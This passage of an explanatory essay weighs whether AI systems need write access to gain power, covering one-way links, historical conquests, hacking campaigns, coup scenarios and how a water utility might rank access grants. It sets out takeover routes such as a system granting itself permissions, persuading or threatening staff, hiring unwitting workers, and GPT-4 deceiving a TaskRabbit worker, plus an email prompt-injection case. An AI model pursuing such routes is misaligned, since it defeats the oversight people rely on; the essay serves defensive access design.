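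Important changes can also require a second approval, so that one credential isn't enough. At the Treasury, an official at the requesting agency must certify a payment before the main payment system will process it. A second approval adds protection only if the AI system can't supply it, as with a fingerprint or a physical security key. A code emailed to an inbox that the AI system reads adds no protection.

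Short-lived tokens limit the damage when a credential leaks, but they protect much better against a system that searches old messages than against one that reads new messages as they arrive. Suppose an inbox receives one login code a day, and each code works for ten minutes. A system that searched the inbox once, at a random moment, would have a 0.7% chance of finding a code that still worked. A system that read every message as it arrived would see every code in time to use it.

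### One-way links

A one-way data link, or data diode, uses hardware to allow reading but prevent writing. Suppose a power station wants an outside AI system to monitor its turbines. The station's end of the link has a light source that sends readings down an optical fibre. The monitoring end has a light detector but no light source, so the AI system can't send anything back through the link, whatever passwords it has learned.

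On an ordinary connection, the receiving computer confirms what has arrived and requests anything missing. It can't do this over a one-way link, so the sender may have to repeat each message. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of getting lost, sending three copies cuts the chance of losing all three to one in a million.

A one-way link would also prevent the kind of mistake that the Treasury made, because an administrator can't make a light detector transmit by choosing the wrong setting. But the link blocks only its own path. If the station also lets engineers log in remotely, whoever receives the readings could still log in with a password that appears in them.

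The link also can't stop people from acting on what the system reports. If the system reports that a turbine bearing is about to fail, an engineer may shut the turbine down. A false report could have the same result, even though no signal passed back through the link. To guard against false reports, the engineer would have to check them against instruments that the AI system doesn't control.

Keys are easier to protect than information that influences people, because a company that discovers a leaked password can still change it. An executive whose emails reveal an affair has no similar remedy, and a one-way link would not stop the system from telling someone about the affair.

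## Why control may still require write access

An AI system behind a one-way link can affect a power station only through the engineers who read its reports. People who think real control requires write access accept that the system might have a lot of influence over those engineers, but they argue that the engineers can end that influence whenever they like.

1. Lasting control over something means being able to enforce decisions about it against people who object, to supply what it needs, or to replace the people who run it if they stop cooperating.
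2. Information does none of this by itself. It only prompts other people to make choices.
3. Those people can refuse, check what they hear and coordinate with one another.
4. So information without write access gives influence that others can withdraw.

The ability to replace people matters most over long periods. Suppose a system's plan depends on a single manager, who has a 95% chance of going along with it each month. The plan has only a 5% chance of lasting five years without a refusal. If the system became persuasive enough to raise the monthly chance to 99%, the five-year chance would rise to 55%. If the plan instead needed only one of three managers to agree each month, and each decided independently with the original 95% chance, it would have a 99% chance of lasting five years. That advantage shrinks if the managers warn each other.

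The first step sets a very high standard, though. No president can personally guard a border or run a power grid. In *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), the American political scientist Gene Sharp argued that every ruler's power comes from the obedience of subjects, who can stop obeying. By that reasoning, even a dictator has only influence that others can withdraw.

A dictator can punish people who stop cooperating. Each soldier obeys because he expects the others to arrest him if he disobeys alone. An AI system that only gives advice usually can't punish anyone for ignoring it, unless it has a secret to threaten them with. Since everyone with power depends on other people, the argument that control requires write access works better as a claim about degree. The degree of control depends on how much people would lose by refusing to cooperate and how many would have to refuse at once.

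### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the best-known version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They argued that people who worry about AI pay too much attention to intelligence, when power is what matters. They define power as "the ability to modify one's environment". A model that can design a sound bridge has a capability, but it also needs a site, a permit, steel and a construction crew to get the bridge built.

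In a later guide to the essay, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor add that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They also think people can keep AI under control even if its goals are wrong, and that doing so doesn't look especially hard.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast it transforms society. For example, AI may well find drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years. They want to reduce such bottlenecks, and ask how to make drug testing quicker. This aim creates some tension, because a slow approval process also gives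 people a chance to say no.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the outside limits won't hold. The group, which forecasts rapid AI progress, expects the most eager adopters, above all AI companies, governments and armed forces, to set the pace. A company with an AI system far more capable than people could use it to overcome other obstacles, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. The group compares relying on monitoring and access limits to relying on ordinary web encryption against Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Everyday security works because most attackers have modest resources and can't overturn the legal order that protects their victims, but a hostile superintelligence might not have those limits.

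This reply depends on a system being able to either persuade the people in charge or break in. The evidence that it could persuade them is weak, because persuasion trials haven't tested requests that people have good reason to refuse. There is better evidence that it could break in, since AI systems have already used credentials they found in data. But a break-in works by gaining write access, so it doesn't count against the claim that control requires such access.

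*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) makes a different objection. It accepts that intelligence isn't enough for power, but points out that powerful people make up for their limits by hiring physicists. An AI system could likewise hire people and other AI systems. The essay also disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that a system would have to prove itself in less critical work before anyone gave it access to consequential decisions. Armed forces already use AI widely, and many people let it answer their messages. Matt Robb only had to choose "always allow" to let an agent give strangers his address.

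Some of the wider argument about superintelligence doesn't address how AI would gain power. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects to treating intelligence as a quantity of power that can grow from animals to humans to AI. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answers that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that some later model will pass human intelligence. Even if he is right about how capable AI will become, his argument doesn't explain how that capability turns into power.

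In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025, the two camps agreed that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can and work on their own at least as well as top humans. They mainly disagree about what happens after that.

### Crete, 1941

War tests foreknowledge more harshly than business or politics does, because the other side is trying to defeat whoever has it. In May 1941, Germany prepared to invade the Greek island of Crete from the air. British codebreakers had read German air force messages, so the island's commander, Bernard Freyberg, knew roughly when the paratroopers would come and which airfields they would try to seize. He had about 40,000 troops and the Germans landed about 22,000, but they still took the island in less than two weeks.

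In *Intelligence in War* (2003), the historian John Keegan uses the battle to argue that knowing an enemy's plans gives little protection without enough force to defeat them. Freyberg's men had little artillery or transport and almost no air support. Many had only recently escaped from mainland Greece, leaving their heavy equipment behind.

The defeat doesn't fit Keegan's lesson perfectly, partly because one of the defending commanders lacked information about his own men. The Germans needed an airfield where they could land reinforcements, and during the first night the New Zealand battalion defending the one at Maleme withdrew from the hill above it. Its commander had lost contact with his forward companies and believed the Germans had overrun them, but some were still holding out. Freyberg had excellent information about the German plan, though historians disagree about how far he misread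 the intercepts, which mentioned a landing by sea as well.

The foreknowledge still helped the defenders, who were waiting near the right places and killed so many paratroopers that Hitler decided against further large airborne invasions. The battle supports the claim that information needs force behind it. It is weaker evidence about a system with no force at all, since the defenders on Crete had the means to fight.

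### Cortés and Pizarro

The conquest of the Americas seems to suggest the opposite. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell two years later. In 1532, Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa with 168 men. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-founded the AI Futures Project, discussed both conquests in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), arguing that a small force with a modest lead in technology and a talent for strategy and diplomacy can sometimes conquer a much larger society by exploiting its divisions.

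Information helped the Spanish conquer the Aztecs and Incas. Malintzin, an enslaved woman who spoke both Nahuatl and Maya, interpreted for Cortés, and through her he learned which peoples resented paying tribute to the Aztecs. Pizarro arrived at the end of a civil war between Atahualpa and his brother. Both conquerors found people who already wanted to fight their enemies, and recruiting such people is much easier than persuading people to do something they oppose.

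*Precedents for the Unprecedented* argues from history that whoever first gains a decisive lead in intelligence and strategy can make formal checks and balances practically irrelevant.

Historians object that the small-force story leaves out most of the people who fought. Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), stresses that tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other local allies fought alongside Cortés, for reasons of their own. Smallpox had also killed much of Tenochtitlan's population before the city fell, including the ruler who succeeded Moctezuma. The conquest was far from complete in 1521 or 1532, since some regions resisted for decades or longer.

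The objection about disease applies less to Kokotajlo's third example, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, because people around the Indian Ocean had long been exposed to European diseases. But he used warships and cannon to seize ports there.

The main problem with using any of these cases to show what information can do is that the conquerors also had weapons. A participant in a discussion at Understanding AI, the journalist Timothy B. Lee's newsletter, argues that Europeans who landed without modern tools or weapons would have needed decades to make guns or other metal tools. The Tlaxcalans fought the Spaniards before joining them, so they had seen what steel swords and horses could do. They might have been much less interested in joining 500 unarmed men who knew a lot about Aztec politics.

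Later events are harder to reconcile with the claim that people can always withdraw their cooperation. Pizarro installed Manco Inca as a puppet ruler, but in 1536 Manco rebelled and besieged the Spaniards in Cusco with an enormous army. Fewer than 200 Spaniards held out for months with the help of other local allies, until reinforcements reached them. Manco's cooperation had been valuable, but by the time he withdrew it, the Spaniards could manage without him.

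### An intruder who reads and one who prepares to act

Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon are Microsoft's names for two hacking groups that the US government links to the Chinese state. China denies involvement. Salt Typhoon broke into telephone and internet companies. In November 2024, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that hackers had stolen customers' call records, copied information about court-ordered surveillance, and accessed the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics.

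Volt Typhoon entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations but stole much less. In February 2024, the same two agencies and the National Security Agency jointly warned that the group had kept its access to some victims for at least five years. They judged that it was getting into position to disrupt infrastructure in a crisis or war, and that its targets and behaviour did not fit ordinary spying.

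US agencies therefore described Volt Typhoon's purpose in graver terms, but they did not clearly rank one campaign above the other. The intelligence agencies' *Annual Threat Assessment* of March 2025 names both in the same sentence, as evidence of China's growing ability to break into American infrastructure.

The groups' methods also differed less than their aims. Salt Typhoon changed settings on the companies' equipment to keep reading, so it had write access too. Volt Typhoon spent most of its time gathering information. Either group could probably have used its access for some of the other's aims.

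Stolen phone calls are valuable to China because it has diplomats, spies and an army that can act on them. If the surveillance records revealed that the FBI was watching a Chinese agent, Beijing could recall the agent. An AI system that read the same records without the means to act would have to find someone else to recall the agent.

In April 2025, hackers took direct control of a dam in Bremanger, western Norway, and opened a valve, releasing nearly 500 extra litres of water a second. This went on for about four hours before anyone stopped it, releasing some 7 million litres in total. Nobody was hurt, and the riverbed could have carried about 40 times that flow. Norway's security service blamed pro-Russian hackers.

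The hackers opened the valve without having to persuade or pressure an engineer. But controlling one valve gained them little except a video, which appeared online. Beate Gangås, the head of the security service, thought such attacks were meant to spread fear. If so, the hackers used write access mainly to send a message, and its power depended on how Norwegians responded.

### Hired hands

The best reply to the argument that control requires write access is that a system can pay people to do what it can't do itself, as a reader argues at Understanding AI. People can already earn money from remote jobs and use it to hire others in cities they will never visit, so an AI system should be able to do the same. If society tried to stop AI from spending money, businesses would press hard to lift the ban.

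An early test showed how little an AI system may need to do to get a person to act for it. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs site, for help with a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. Researchers had set up the exercise and helped the model use the site, so the test is much better evidence of the worker's willingness than of the model's initiative.

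People also commit serious crimes for employers they have never met. In March 2024, a group of men set fire to a London warehouse that held supplies for Ukraine. Dylan Earl, who organised the attack, had been in touch with the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, through the messaging app Telegram. A British court sentenced him to 17 years in prison in October 2025. His recruiters needed only a phone and the promise of money, and stayed out of reach of the British police.

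Earl knew he was working for Russia's side, but an AI system could hide who was hiring and split a job into tasks that each look harmless. One person might rent a van, another collect a parcel and a third leave it at an address. Each could check their own task and find nothing wrong. The option to refuse gives little protection when people don't know what they are helping with.

Lee answers that this works only for small projects. He imagines an AI system with a trillion dollars and the mental labour of a million workers, and asks how it would build an army. A large factory needs a permit almost everywhere in the developed world, and local officials will want to meet the chief executive and hear what the factory is for. The workers will eventually realise what they are making, and some will tell the government. On a deserted island, the system would first have to build ports and airports,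 and someone would notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops could make small arms, but he thinks a world war would also require heavy equipment that is hard to hide.

Suppose an AI system hires people without telling them its plan, and each worker has a 0.1% chance per year of working it out and reporting it. The chance of exposure within a year is then 0.3% for a job with three workers and 86% for a factory with 2,000, even if the workers never share what they know. Secrecy gets harder with every person hired, so a system could more easily hire people to carry out one act of sabotage than to keep control of anything large.

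A large workforce would not always have to be secret. A profitable company that took its orders from an AI system could employ thousands of people who saw nothing to report. It would pay taxes, sign leases and obey inspectors, and courts could freeze its accounts. It might become very powerful by ordinary standards, but in most places it would need a person to sign documents on its behalf, and that person could be dismissed, bribed or arrested.

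Paying people requires write access, so an AI system's ability to hire them doesn't show that information alone is enough to gain power. A system that could only send messages would need a partner to pay the workers, and the partner, like the workers, could back out.

### Advice that people can't afford to ignore

Some people already follow instructions from software all day without being bribed or deceived. Another reader at Understanding AI gives the example of an Amazon warehouse, where workers take items off shelves and pack them as the system directs. If a rogue AI system took over the software, it could send products anywhere, and the workers would see nothing unusual. A navigation app could likewise send large numbers of drivers down the wrong road.

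In these cases an output channel works almost like write access, because people follow the instructions without considering each one. Lee found the examples interesting but had trouble seeing how traffic jams could lead to taking over the world. Drivers would soon stop using an app that kept sending them into traffic. The influence lasts only while the advice is good enough to keep following, so a system could occasionally give a slanted instruction but could not sustain an obvious campaign of them.

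People may keep following bad advice if stopping would cost them more. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to schedule its operations, and a manager discovers that the schedule favours one supplier, which costs the hospital 20 a month. Returning to manual scheduling would cost 500, because the staff who used to do it have left. The switch would take 25 months to pay for itself, so a manager who expects to leave in two years will probably keep using the system. If the hospital had kept enough trained staff to switch back for 100, the switch would pay for itself in five months.

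The manager in this example can check, refuse and call a meeting, and still does nothing. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same point about switching off AI systems in finance, medicine or communications. An organisation may keep its legal authority and physical access to the off switch but have no workable way to run its services without the system. They add that independent backups, retained expertise and regular practice can make a shutdown less disruptive.

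AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* describes a gradual route of this kind, in which superhuman AI systems accumulate power and resources until they control the future. Dependence would help them, because each decision that people hand over makes the next one harder to take back. But a system can't tell from dependence alone what people will tolerate. The hospital would accept a loss of 20 a month, but it would willingly pay the 500 if a schedule endangered patients.

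Governments may depend on AI advice too, though it is hard to know how much. In April 2025, several news organisations suggested that a chatbot had helped calculate the tariffs the United States had just announced. The AI Futures Project notes that four popular models gave much the same formula when people asked them how to calculate such tariffs. The government denied that AI was responsible but didn't say who had done the calculation. If a chatbot did suggest the formula, it influenced world trade without write access. But when President Trump suspended most of the higher rates for 90 days a week later, after sharp falls in the markets, a chatbot without write access could not have stopped him.

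### Replacing the people who can refuse

Everything so far assumes that rulers and AI systems need other people. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could end that need. Even dictators rely on soldiers to fight, officials to carry out policy and workers to keep the economy going, which spreads power through society. If AI systems and robots could do all these jobs, a head of state could replace people who might refuse orders with machines that would obey. Strikes and civil disobedience would lose much of their force because the ruler would no longer need the people taking part.

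A ruler wouldn't have to replace everyone. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the way. It also describes a scenario in which the transfer might happen without anyone planning a coup. A country facing a powerful rival hurries to replace soldiers with robots. The robots' developers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict.

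In most of these scenarios, a person uses AI systems to gain power. But Forethought also considers systems that only pretend to share the ruler's goals. A coup that relied on them might succeed at first, but the systems could then seize power for themselves.

This is the most serious challenge to the idea that people can always withdraw their cooperation, but it also supports the claim that control requires write access. The machines in Forethought's scenarios matter because they carry weapons, process payments and run government offices. If an AI system could read every file in the defence ministry but command nothing, soldiers would be as free to disobey as before. The system could still advise a leader on how to get round them, and Forethought counts strategic advice among the dangers, but the leader would need other people or machines to carry out the plan.

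Forethought says its scenarios require AI much more advanced than anything that existed in 2025. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales argues that the most radical forms of human disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI systems, and that the case for expecting such systems is speculative.

### What robots can do

How soon machines could replace people depends partly on robots, and a robot that usually succeeds at single tasks may still fail at longer jobs. Suppose a language model could control a humanoid robot and succeed at 61% of simple tasks. The robot would finish a job that needed five such tasks in a row only about 8% of the time. If the 61% came from a simulation, the real figure could be lower, because a simulation may leave out worn joints, wet floors and people who get in the way.

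A robot that succeeded at 96% of tasks would finish the same job 82% of the time, but it would still fail at about one task in 25. This might be acceptable in a factory with staff nearby, but it would be a serious problem for an AI system trying to manage without people.

Such a system would also have to keep itself running, and it would soon stop working if it drove away the people who maintain its electricity supply. In his essay on AI takeover, Lee noted that few if any robots could repair overhead power lines, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers. Self-driving vehicles have since improved, but Forethought wrote in 2025 that robots would need significant technological progress to match people at every task.

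In the long run, cost may be less of an obstacle to using robots than skill. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot cost about $18 an hour to operate in 2025, and that mass production could bring this below $1. If robots became as skilled as people at that price, employers would have a strong reason to buy them in huge numbers, and these ordinary purchases would give AI systems the means to act.

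AI systems already drive cars on public roads. In October 2023, California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a taxi company owned by General Motors, after one of its cars hit and dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. Cruise then paused its driverless operations across the country. The cars were as capable as before, but they no longer carried passengers without a human driver.

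## Which access grants matter most

Whoever deploys an AI system can limit what it may do, much as California limited Cruise's taxis. But a system with no access grants is useless, so the deployer has to decide which grants call for the most caution.

Suppose a city water utility serves 200,000 people and wants an AI system to help run it. It could grant the system any of seven things:

- reading sensors, which measure pressure, flow and tank levels
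- reading customer records, including addresses, bills and meter readings
- reading staff email
- sending messages to staff, customers and suppliers
- starting payments
- commanding valves
- administering permissions, which means deciding what each account may do, including the system's own

Six questions help to compare these grants:

1. How much can one action change?
2. How fast does the change happen?
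3. Can people undo it?
4. Must a person agree first?
5. Would anyone notice?
6. Could the system use the grant to obtain others?

### Three frameworks for limiting access

Researchers don't agree on which abilities an AI system would need to escape human control, or how strong those abilities would have to be. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) therefore concentrate on what people can already decide. Their *Loss of Control Playbook*, written at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, recommends limits on three things:

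- The deployment context is what the system is for and where it works. A military system that transcribes old documents poses less risk than one that helps to aim weapons.
- Affordances are the resources and opportunities through which the system could affect the world, such as an internet connection.
- Permissions are what the system may do with its affordances.

The AI system needs both an affordance and a permission to move a valve at the utility. A network connection to the valves is the affordance, and an account authorized to operate them provides the permission.

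Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes if a malfunction could do severe damage and could spread before anyone had time to respond. They count critical infrastructure as high-stakes and note that EU law lists drinking water among the most critical sectors. The risk also depends on how the system is used, so one that only drafted a water utility's newsletter would pose much less risk than one that ran its pumps.

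An assistant that manages someone's inbox, for example, doesn't need general internet access to answer email, and it doesn't need permission to delete messages, because archiving them is enough. It could see when its user is busy without seeing why, and read only the conversation it is answering. The user could approve each email before it goes out.

The *International AI Safety Report* has a similar list: how critical the surrounding systems are, and what access and permissions the AI system has. Bengio and colleagues credit the list to the Playbook, and Stix helped to write their report, so the two frameworks aren't independent support for each other. Their version of access explicitly includes personalised conversations through a chatbot or social media, so talking to people counts as a way of affecting the world. They also warn that competition may push companies to loosen limits that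 are costly to keep.

OWASP is a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of software security risks. Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* traces damaging actions by AI systems in ordinary applications to three causes. Excessive functionality means that a tool can do more than the task requires, such as a document reader that can also delete files. Excessive permissions mean that the account behind the tool has too many rights. Excessive autonomy means that the system can take high-impact actions without anyone's approval.

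In one scenario, an assistant meant only to summarise email has a tool that can also send it, and a prompt injection makes the assistant forward sensitive information to an attacker. The developer could have prevented this by giving the assistant a tool that can only read email, limiting its credential to reading, or requiring the user to press "send".

OWASP also recommends that the system receiving a request check it against the rules, so that the AI model doesn't decide what it may do. Logs and rate limits can reduce the damage from a harmful action, though they can't prevent it. Suppose the utility's AI system may start ten payments a day of up to $2,000 each, and an accountant checks the account once a week. The system could misdirect up to $140,000 before anyone noticed, or up to $20,000 if the accountant checked daily.

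In August 2026, excessive agency rose from sixth to third on OWASP's list of risks for applications built on language models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Disclosure of sensitive information stayed second, behind prompt injection. The ranking relies partly on expert judgment, and prompt injection wouldn't have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says that the experts and the incident data agree most clearly on excessive agency. Zenity has an interest in such risks, but the list did draw on thousands of real incidents.

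All three frameworks support removing any access the task doesn't need as a first step. A system that looks for leaks needs sensor readings but not staff email. However, none of them measures how much power a particular grant adds, so a utility that needs both valve control and messaging can't use the frameworks to decide which to guard more closely.

The Playbook's cost estimates for published scenarios come closest to showing which access grants matter most. Stix and colleagues put the cost of an email assistant that slowly makes Americans more anxious at about $6.3 billion a year, and the cost of a regional conflict that military AI sets off at about $5.5 trillion. But the scenarios differ in almost every way, so the figures don't show how much of the difference in cost comes from the access grants.

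### The seven grants compared

The table answers the six questions for a utility that requires no approvals and hasn't separated its office network from its valves.

| Grant | How much can one action change? | How fast? | Can people undo it? | Must a person agree first? | Would anyone notice? | Could it lead to other grants? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read sensors | Nothing until someone acts on the data | Hours to days | They can't make the system unread it | Yes | Only from access logs | Rarely |
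| Read customer records | Nothing until someone acts, but one search can cover every customer | Hours to days | They can't make the system unread them | Yes | Only from access logs | Rarely |
| Read staff email | Nothing until someone acts or the system uses a password it finds | Seconds to days | They can change passwords, but secrets stay known | Not if the system can use a password | Only from access logs | Often |
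| Send messages | Anything from one person's decision to a whole city's behaviour | Minutes to days | Partly, with a correction | Yes, the recipient | Usually, unless the recipient believes a false message | Yes, if staff agree |
| Start payments | Up to the payment limit | Seconds to days | Sometimes | No | When someone checks the account | Sometimes, by buying services |
| Command valves | The water supply of a district | Seconds to minutes | They can reset the valve but not unburst a pipe | No | Usually soon | Rarely |
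| Administer permissions | Nothing by itself, but it can unlock the rest | Seconds | They can reset permissions but not undo how the system used them | No | Only if someone reviews the changes | Yes, all of them |

For a moderately capable system with unknown intentions, a reasonable ranking of access grants, from most to least concerning, is permissions, valves, payments, messages, staff email, customer records and sensors.

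One of the six answers can outweigh the rest, so adding up their scores wouldn't produce this order. For example, administering permissions doesn't directly change anything in the world, but a system that can give itself any other grant has at least as much power as the most dangerous of those grants would provide. Control of permissions therefore can't rank below control of valves.

Access to valves ranks above access to payments because the utility can limit the size of a payment and sometimes recover it, while a pressure surge can break a pipe or injure someone. Access to staff email ranks above access to customer records because email is more likely to contain working passwords.

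Payments and messages are the hardest grants to rank against each other, but messages should rank higher when the payment limit is low and messaging is unrestricted. Payments need no one's agreement, but a $2,000 limit makes each one fairly harmless, whereas a message can reach everyone at once. Suppose the system falsely warns the whole city that the water is about to go off and tells people to fill their baths. The city has 80,000 households and normally uses about 2.5 million litres an hour. If a quarter of the households each ran a 150-litre bath within an hour, they would use another 3 million litres, more than doubling demand. Pressure could fall across the city even though the system had not operated any valves.

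### How combinations change the order

A utility that reviews its seven access grants one at a time will not assess the 21 possible pairs, some of which are much more dangerous than either grant alone.

A system that can read customer records can't do anything with them if it has no output channel. But one that can only send messages could tell all 80,000 households to pay an overdue bill into a new account controlled by an accomplice, even with no information about those customers. If 0.1% paid and 1% reported the message, it would bring in 80 payments and 800 reports.

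With the records, the system could write only to the 4,000 households that really are behind, and give each the correct name and amount. If 5% of them paid and 1% reported the message, it would collect 200 payments and prompt 40 reports. That is more than twice as many payments as without the records, and a twentieth of the reports. The records can make this much difference, despite the small effect of personal data in persuasion trials, because they identify whom to contact and supply facts that make the false message look genuine.

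The utility could weaken this combination without blocking either grant. It could limit the system to sending customers fixed notices that staff have approved, such as a warning about a likely leak. Knowing who owes money would then have little effect on what the system can say, though it could still choose who gets each notice.

Read access can also make another grant safer. A system that controls valves needs to read the sensors to avoid mistakes such as overfilling a tank. But a system trying to cause damage could use the same readings to find the pipes under most strain. Combining the two grants can therefore raise or lower the risk, depending partly on what the system is trying to do.

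Other dangers come from how the parts work together, even if none of them is faulty. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) adapts a safety engineering method for finding such cases. The method starts from the losses people want to avoid, then maps who or what controls each process, through which equipment and with what feedback. Suppose a tank fills at 1,000 litres a minute and its level reading arrives ten minutes late. An AI system that closes the valve as soon as the reading shows a full tank will spill 10,000 litres. The sensor, valve and AI system would all have worked as designed, so reviewing each grant separately could easily miss the problem.

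Many of these comparisons are unnecessary if a system can administer permissions, because it can then grant itself any combination of access that the permission software controls. But if the valves sit behind a one-way link, no change of settings in the office will let the system command them.

### A system that makes mistakes

The best argument for ranking valve access first assumes a system that has no aims of its own but sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose it gets one in a thousand actions wrong, whichever grant it uses. The volumes and losses below are invented to illustrate the comparison.

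| Grant | Actions a year | Mistakes a year | Average loss per mistake | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command valves | 15,000 | 15 | $10,000 | $150,000 |
| Start payments | 6,000 | 6 | $1,000 | $6,000 |
| Send messages | 50,000 | 50 | $50 | $2,500 |
| Administer permissions | 500 | 0.5 | $2,000 | $1,000 |

Access to the valves matters most because the system uses them often and nobody can catch a wrong command before it affects the water. Messaging matters less because recipients catch many wrong messages, and a random error is very unlikely to produce a convincing citywide warning. The ability to change permissions, which ranked first in the earlier order, comes last because most mistaken changes just give an employee access to a folder they never open.

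The top-ranked grant would change only if these figures were far off. The average valve mistake would have to cost $400, rather than $10,000, for valves and payments to rank equally. Automatic limits on how far or how fast a valve can move might lower the cost that much, so the case for putting valves first is weaker at a utility with good mechanical safeguards.

It also weakens as the system improves. If only one action in 100,000 went wrong, the expected loss from valves would fall to $1,500 a year.

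### A system with aims of its own

A system that makes random mistakes will rarely take the most harmful action available, but one with a goal can look for the action that best serves that goal. Suppose one in a thousand possible permission changes would give the AI system control of every valve. If it made one mistake every two years, it would make that change by accident about once in 2,000 years. A system that wanted control of the valves could make that change on its first day.

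When a system is highly capable and has its own aims, the best reason to put permissions first is that it could use them to expand its own access. It doesn't need to persuade anyone, and the change takes seconds and may look like routine administration. Stix and colleagues give a similar example, in which an AI system that manages credentials for a cloud computing account increases its own privileges.

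Permission to send messages arguably ranks second, because the system might use it to persuade someone to grant the other kinds of access. The utility expects the system to write to staff all day, so a request for wider access wouldn't stand out. The system could ask several administrators, wait for a busy week, or give a true reason, such as a leak it could fix sooner if it could control the valves. If it could also read staff email, it would know whom to ask and might find something to threaten them with.

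Valves may be less useful to such a system if it aims to stay in operation or gather resources, because flooding a street would achieve neither and would probably get it switched off. If it aims to damage the city, valves rank near the top of the list again.

The argument for messages is weaker than the one for permissions, because it depends on people agreeing to requests they have good reason to refuse. The utility can also make such requests harder. Stix and colleagues suggest considering whether an assistant should be able to ask its user for more permissions, and think the risk of manipulation is probably low if it can't.

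Permission to read email should rank higher than it otherwise would, even at a utility that trusts its AI system completely, because a prompt injection in an email can let an outsider use the system's skill for their own aims.

A utility that can't tell which kind of system it has can also consider how much staff time each restriction would take. If a person needs five minutes for each permission change, making all 500 by hand takes about 42 hours a year. Approving 15,000 valve commands at the same pace would take 1,250 hours. Permission administration is the easiest grant to refuse because it is potentially the most dangerous and saves the least work.

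### Official guidance for industrial systems

Nine cybersecurity agencies from seven countries have published voluntary advice on AI in operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. In CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the agencies clearly prefer letting AI systems read data to letting them control equipment. They recommend that operators send data out of the industrial network for the AI system to use, instead of giving the system a lasting connection into the network. When the data has to reach business networks, they recommend one-way transfers.

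The agencies also advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, partly because AI may respond too slowly and problems can escalate before staff notice. They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", since they can invent plausible but false information. The agencies expect simpler predictive models to work close to the equipment, and language models to work mainly in business networks, on data that has already left the industrial side.

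On this advice, the water utility would let its AI system read exported sensor data and recommend valve changes, which an engineer would make. If the utility automated some valves, it would set safe limits and keep a way to return to manual control or ordinary automation.

The agencies see risk even in read-only access. One of their examples is a system with such access that predicts when equipment will need maintenance. They want operators to log everything it reads and recommends, watch for unusual predictions and test it for weaknesses. Bad advice could lead staff to replace good equipment.

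False alarms are a particular problem because real failures are rare. Suppose the utility has 200 pumps, each of which fails once every five years, and the system checks every pump daily. That would mean 40 real failures a year in 73,000 checks. If the system caught every failure but raised a false alarm in 1% of the other checks, there would be about 730 false alarms a year, and only one alarm in 19 would be real. Staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms. CISA and its partners recommend training staff to check an AI system's output against other sensors or their own senses, and warn that people who rely too heavily on AI may lose the skill to run equipment by hand.

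Collecting the data in one place creates another risk, because an intruder who steals it can plan more precise damage. The agencies single out network diagrams and other engineering records, which stay useful to attackers for years. The utility ranks sensor readings last among its concerns, but a complete archive of them, stored with the plans of the network, should rank higher.

The agencies mostly list faults, attacks and overreliance as risks, so their advice fits the case for ranking valve access first. But a one-way transfer would also stop a system with its own aims from using new permissions to reach the valves.

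### What payment rules require

The main American and European payment laws predate AI agents. Their rules mostly depend on whether the account holder authorised a payment, not on whether a person looked at it.

The main law governing an American utility's bank transfers is Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which the states have adopted. A bank and its business customer agree on a security procedure, such as a password and a code from a device. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer usually bears the loss from a payment it didn't authorise. The customer can avoid the loss by proving that the order came neither from anyone it had trusted with payments nor from anyone who gained access through a source it controlled. A utility that had given its AI system the password and the device would find that hard to prove.

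American consumers have stronger protection against unauthorised transfers. But under Regulation E, a federal rule, a payment generally doesn't count as unauthorised if it was made by someone the consumer gave their card or password to, unless the consumer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. The rule was written with people in mind, so it's unclear how it applies to an AI agent.

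The EU's second Payment Services Directive comes closer to requiring a person to approve each payment. For most electronic payments, the payer has to prove their identity with two of three things: something they know, something they have and something they are, such as a fingerprint. For online payments, the approval must also be tied to a specific amount and payee. But the rules exempt small payments, payments to payees the customer has marked as trusted, and payments through dedicated business systems that regulators consider equally secure. A European utility using such a business system might legally be able to let software send payments without anyone approving each one.

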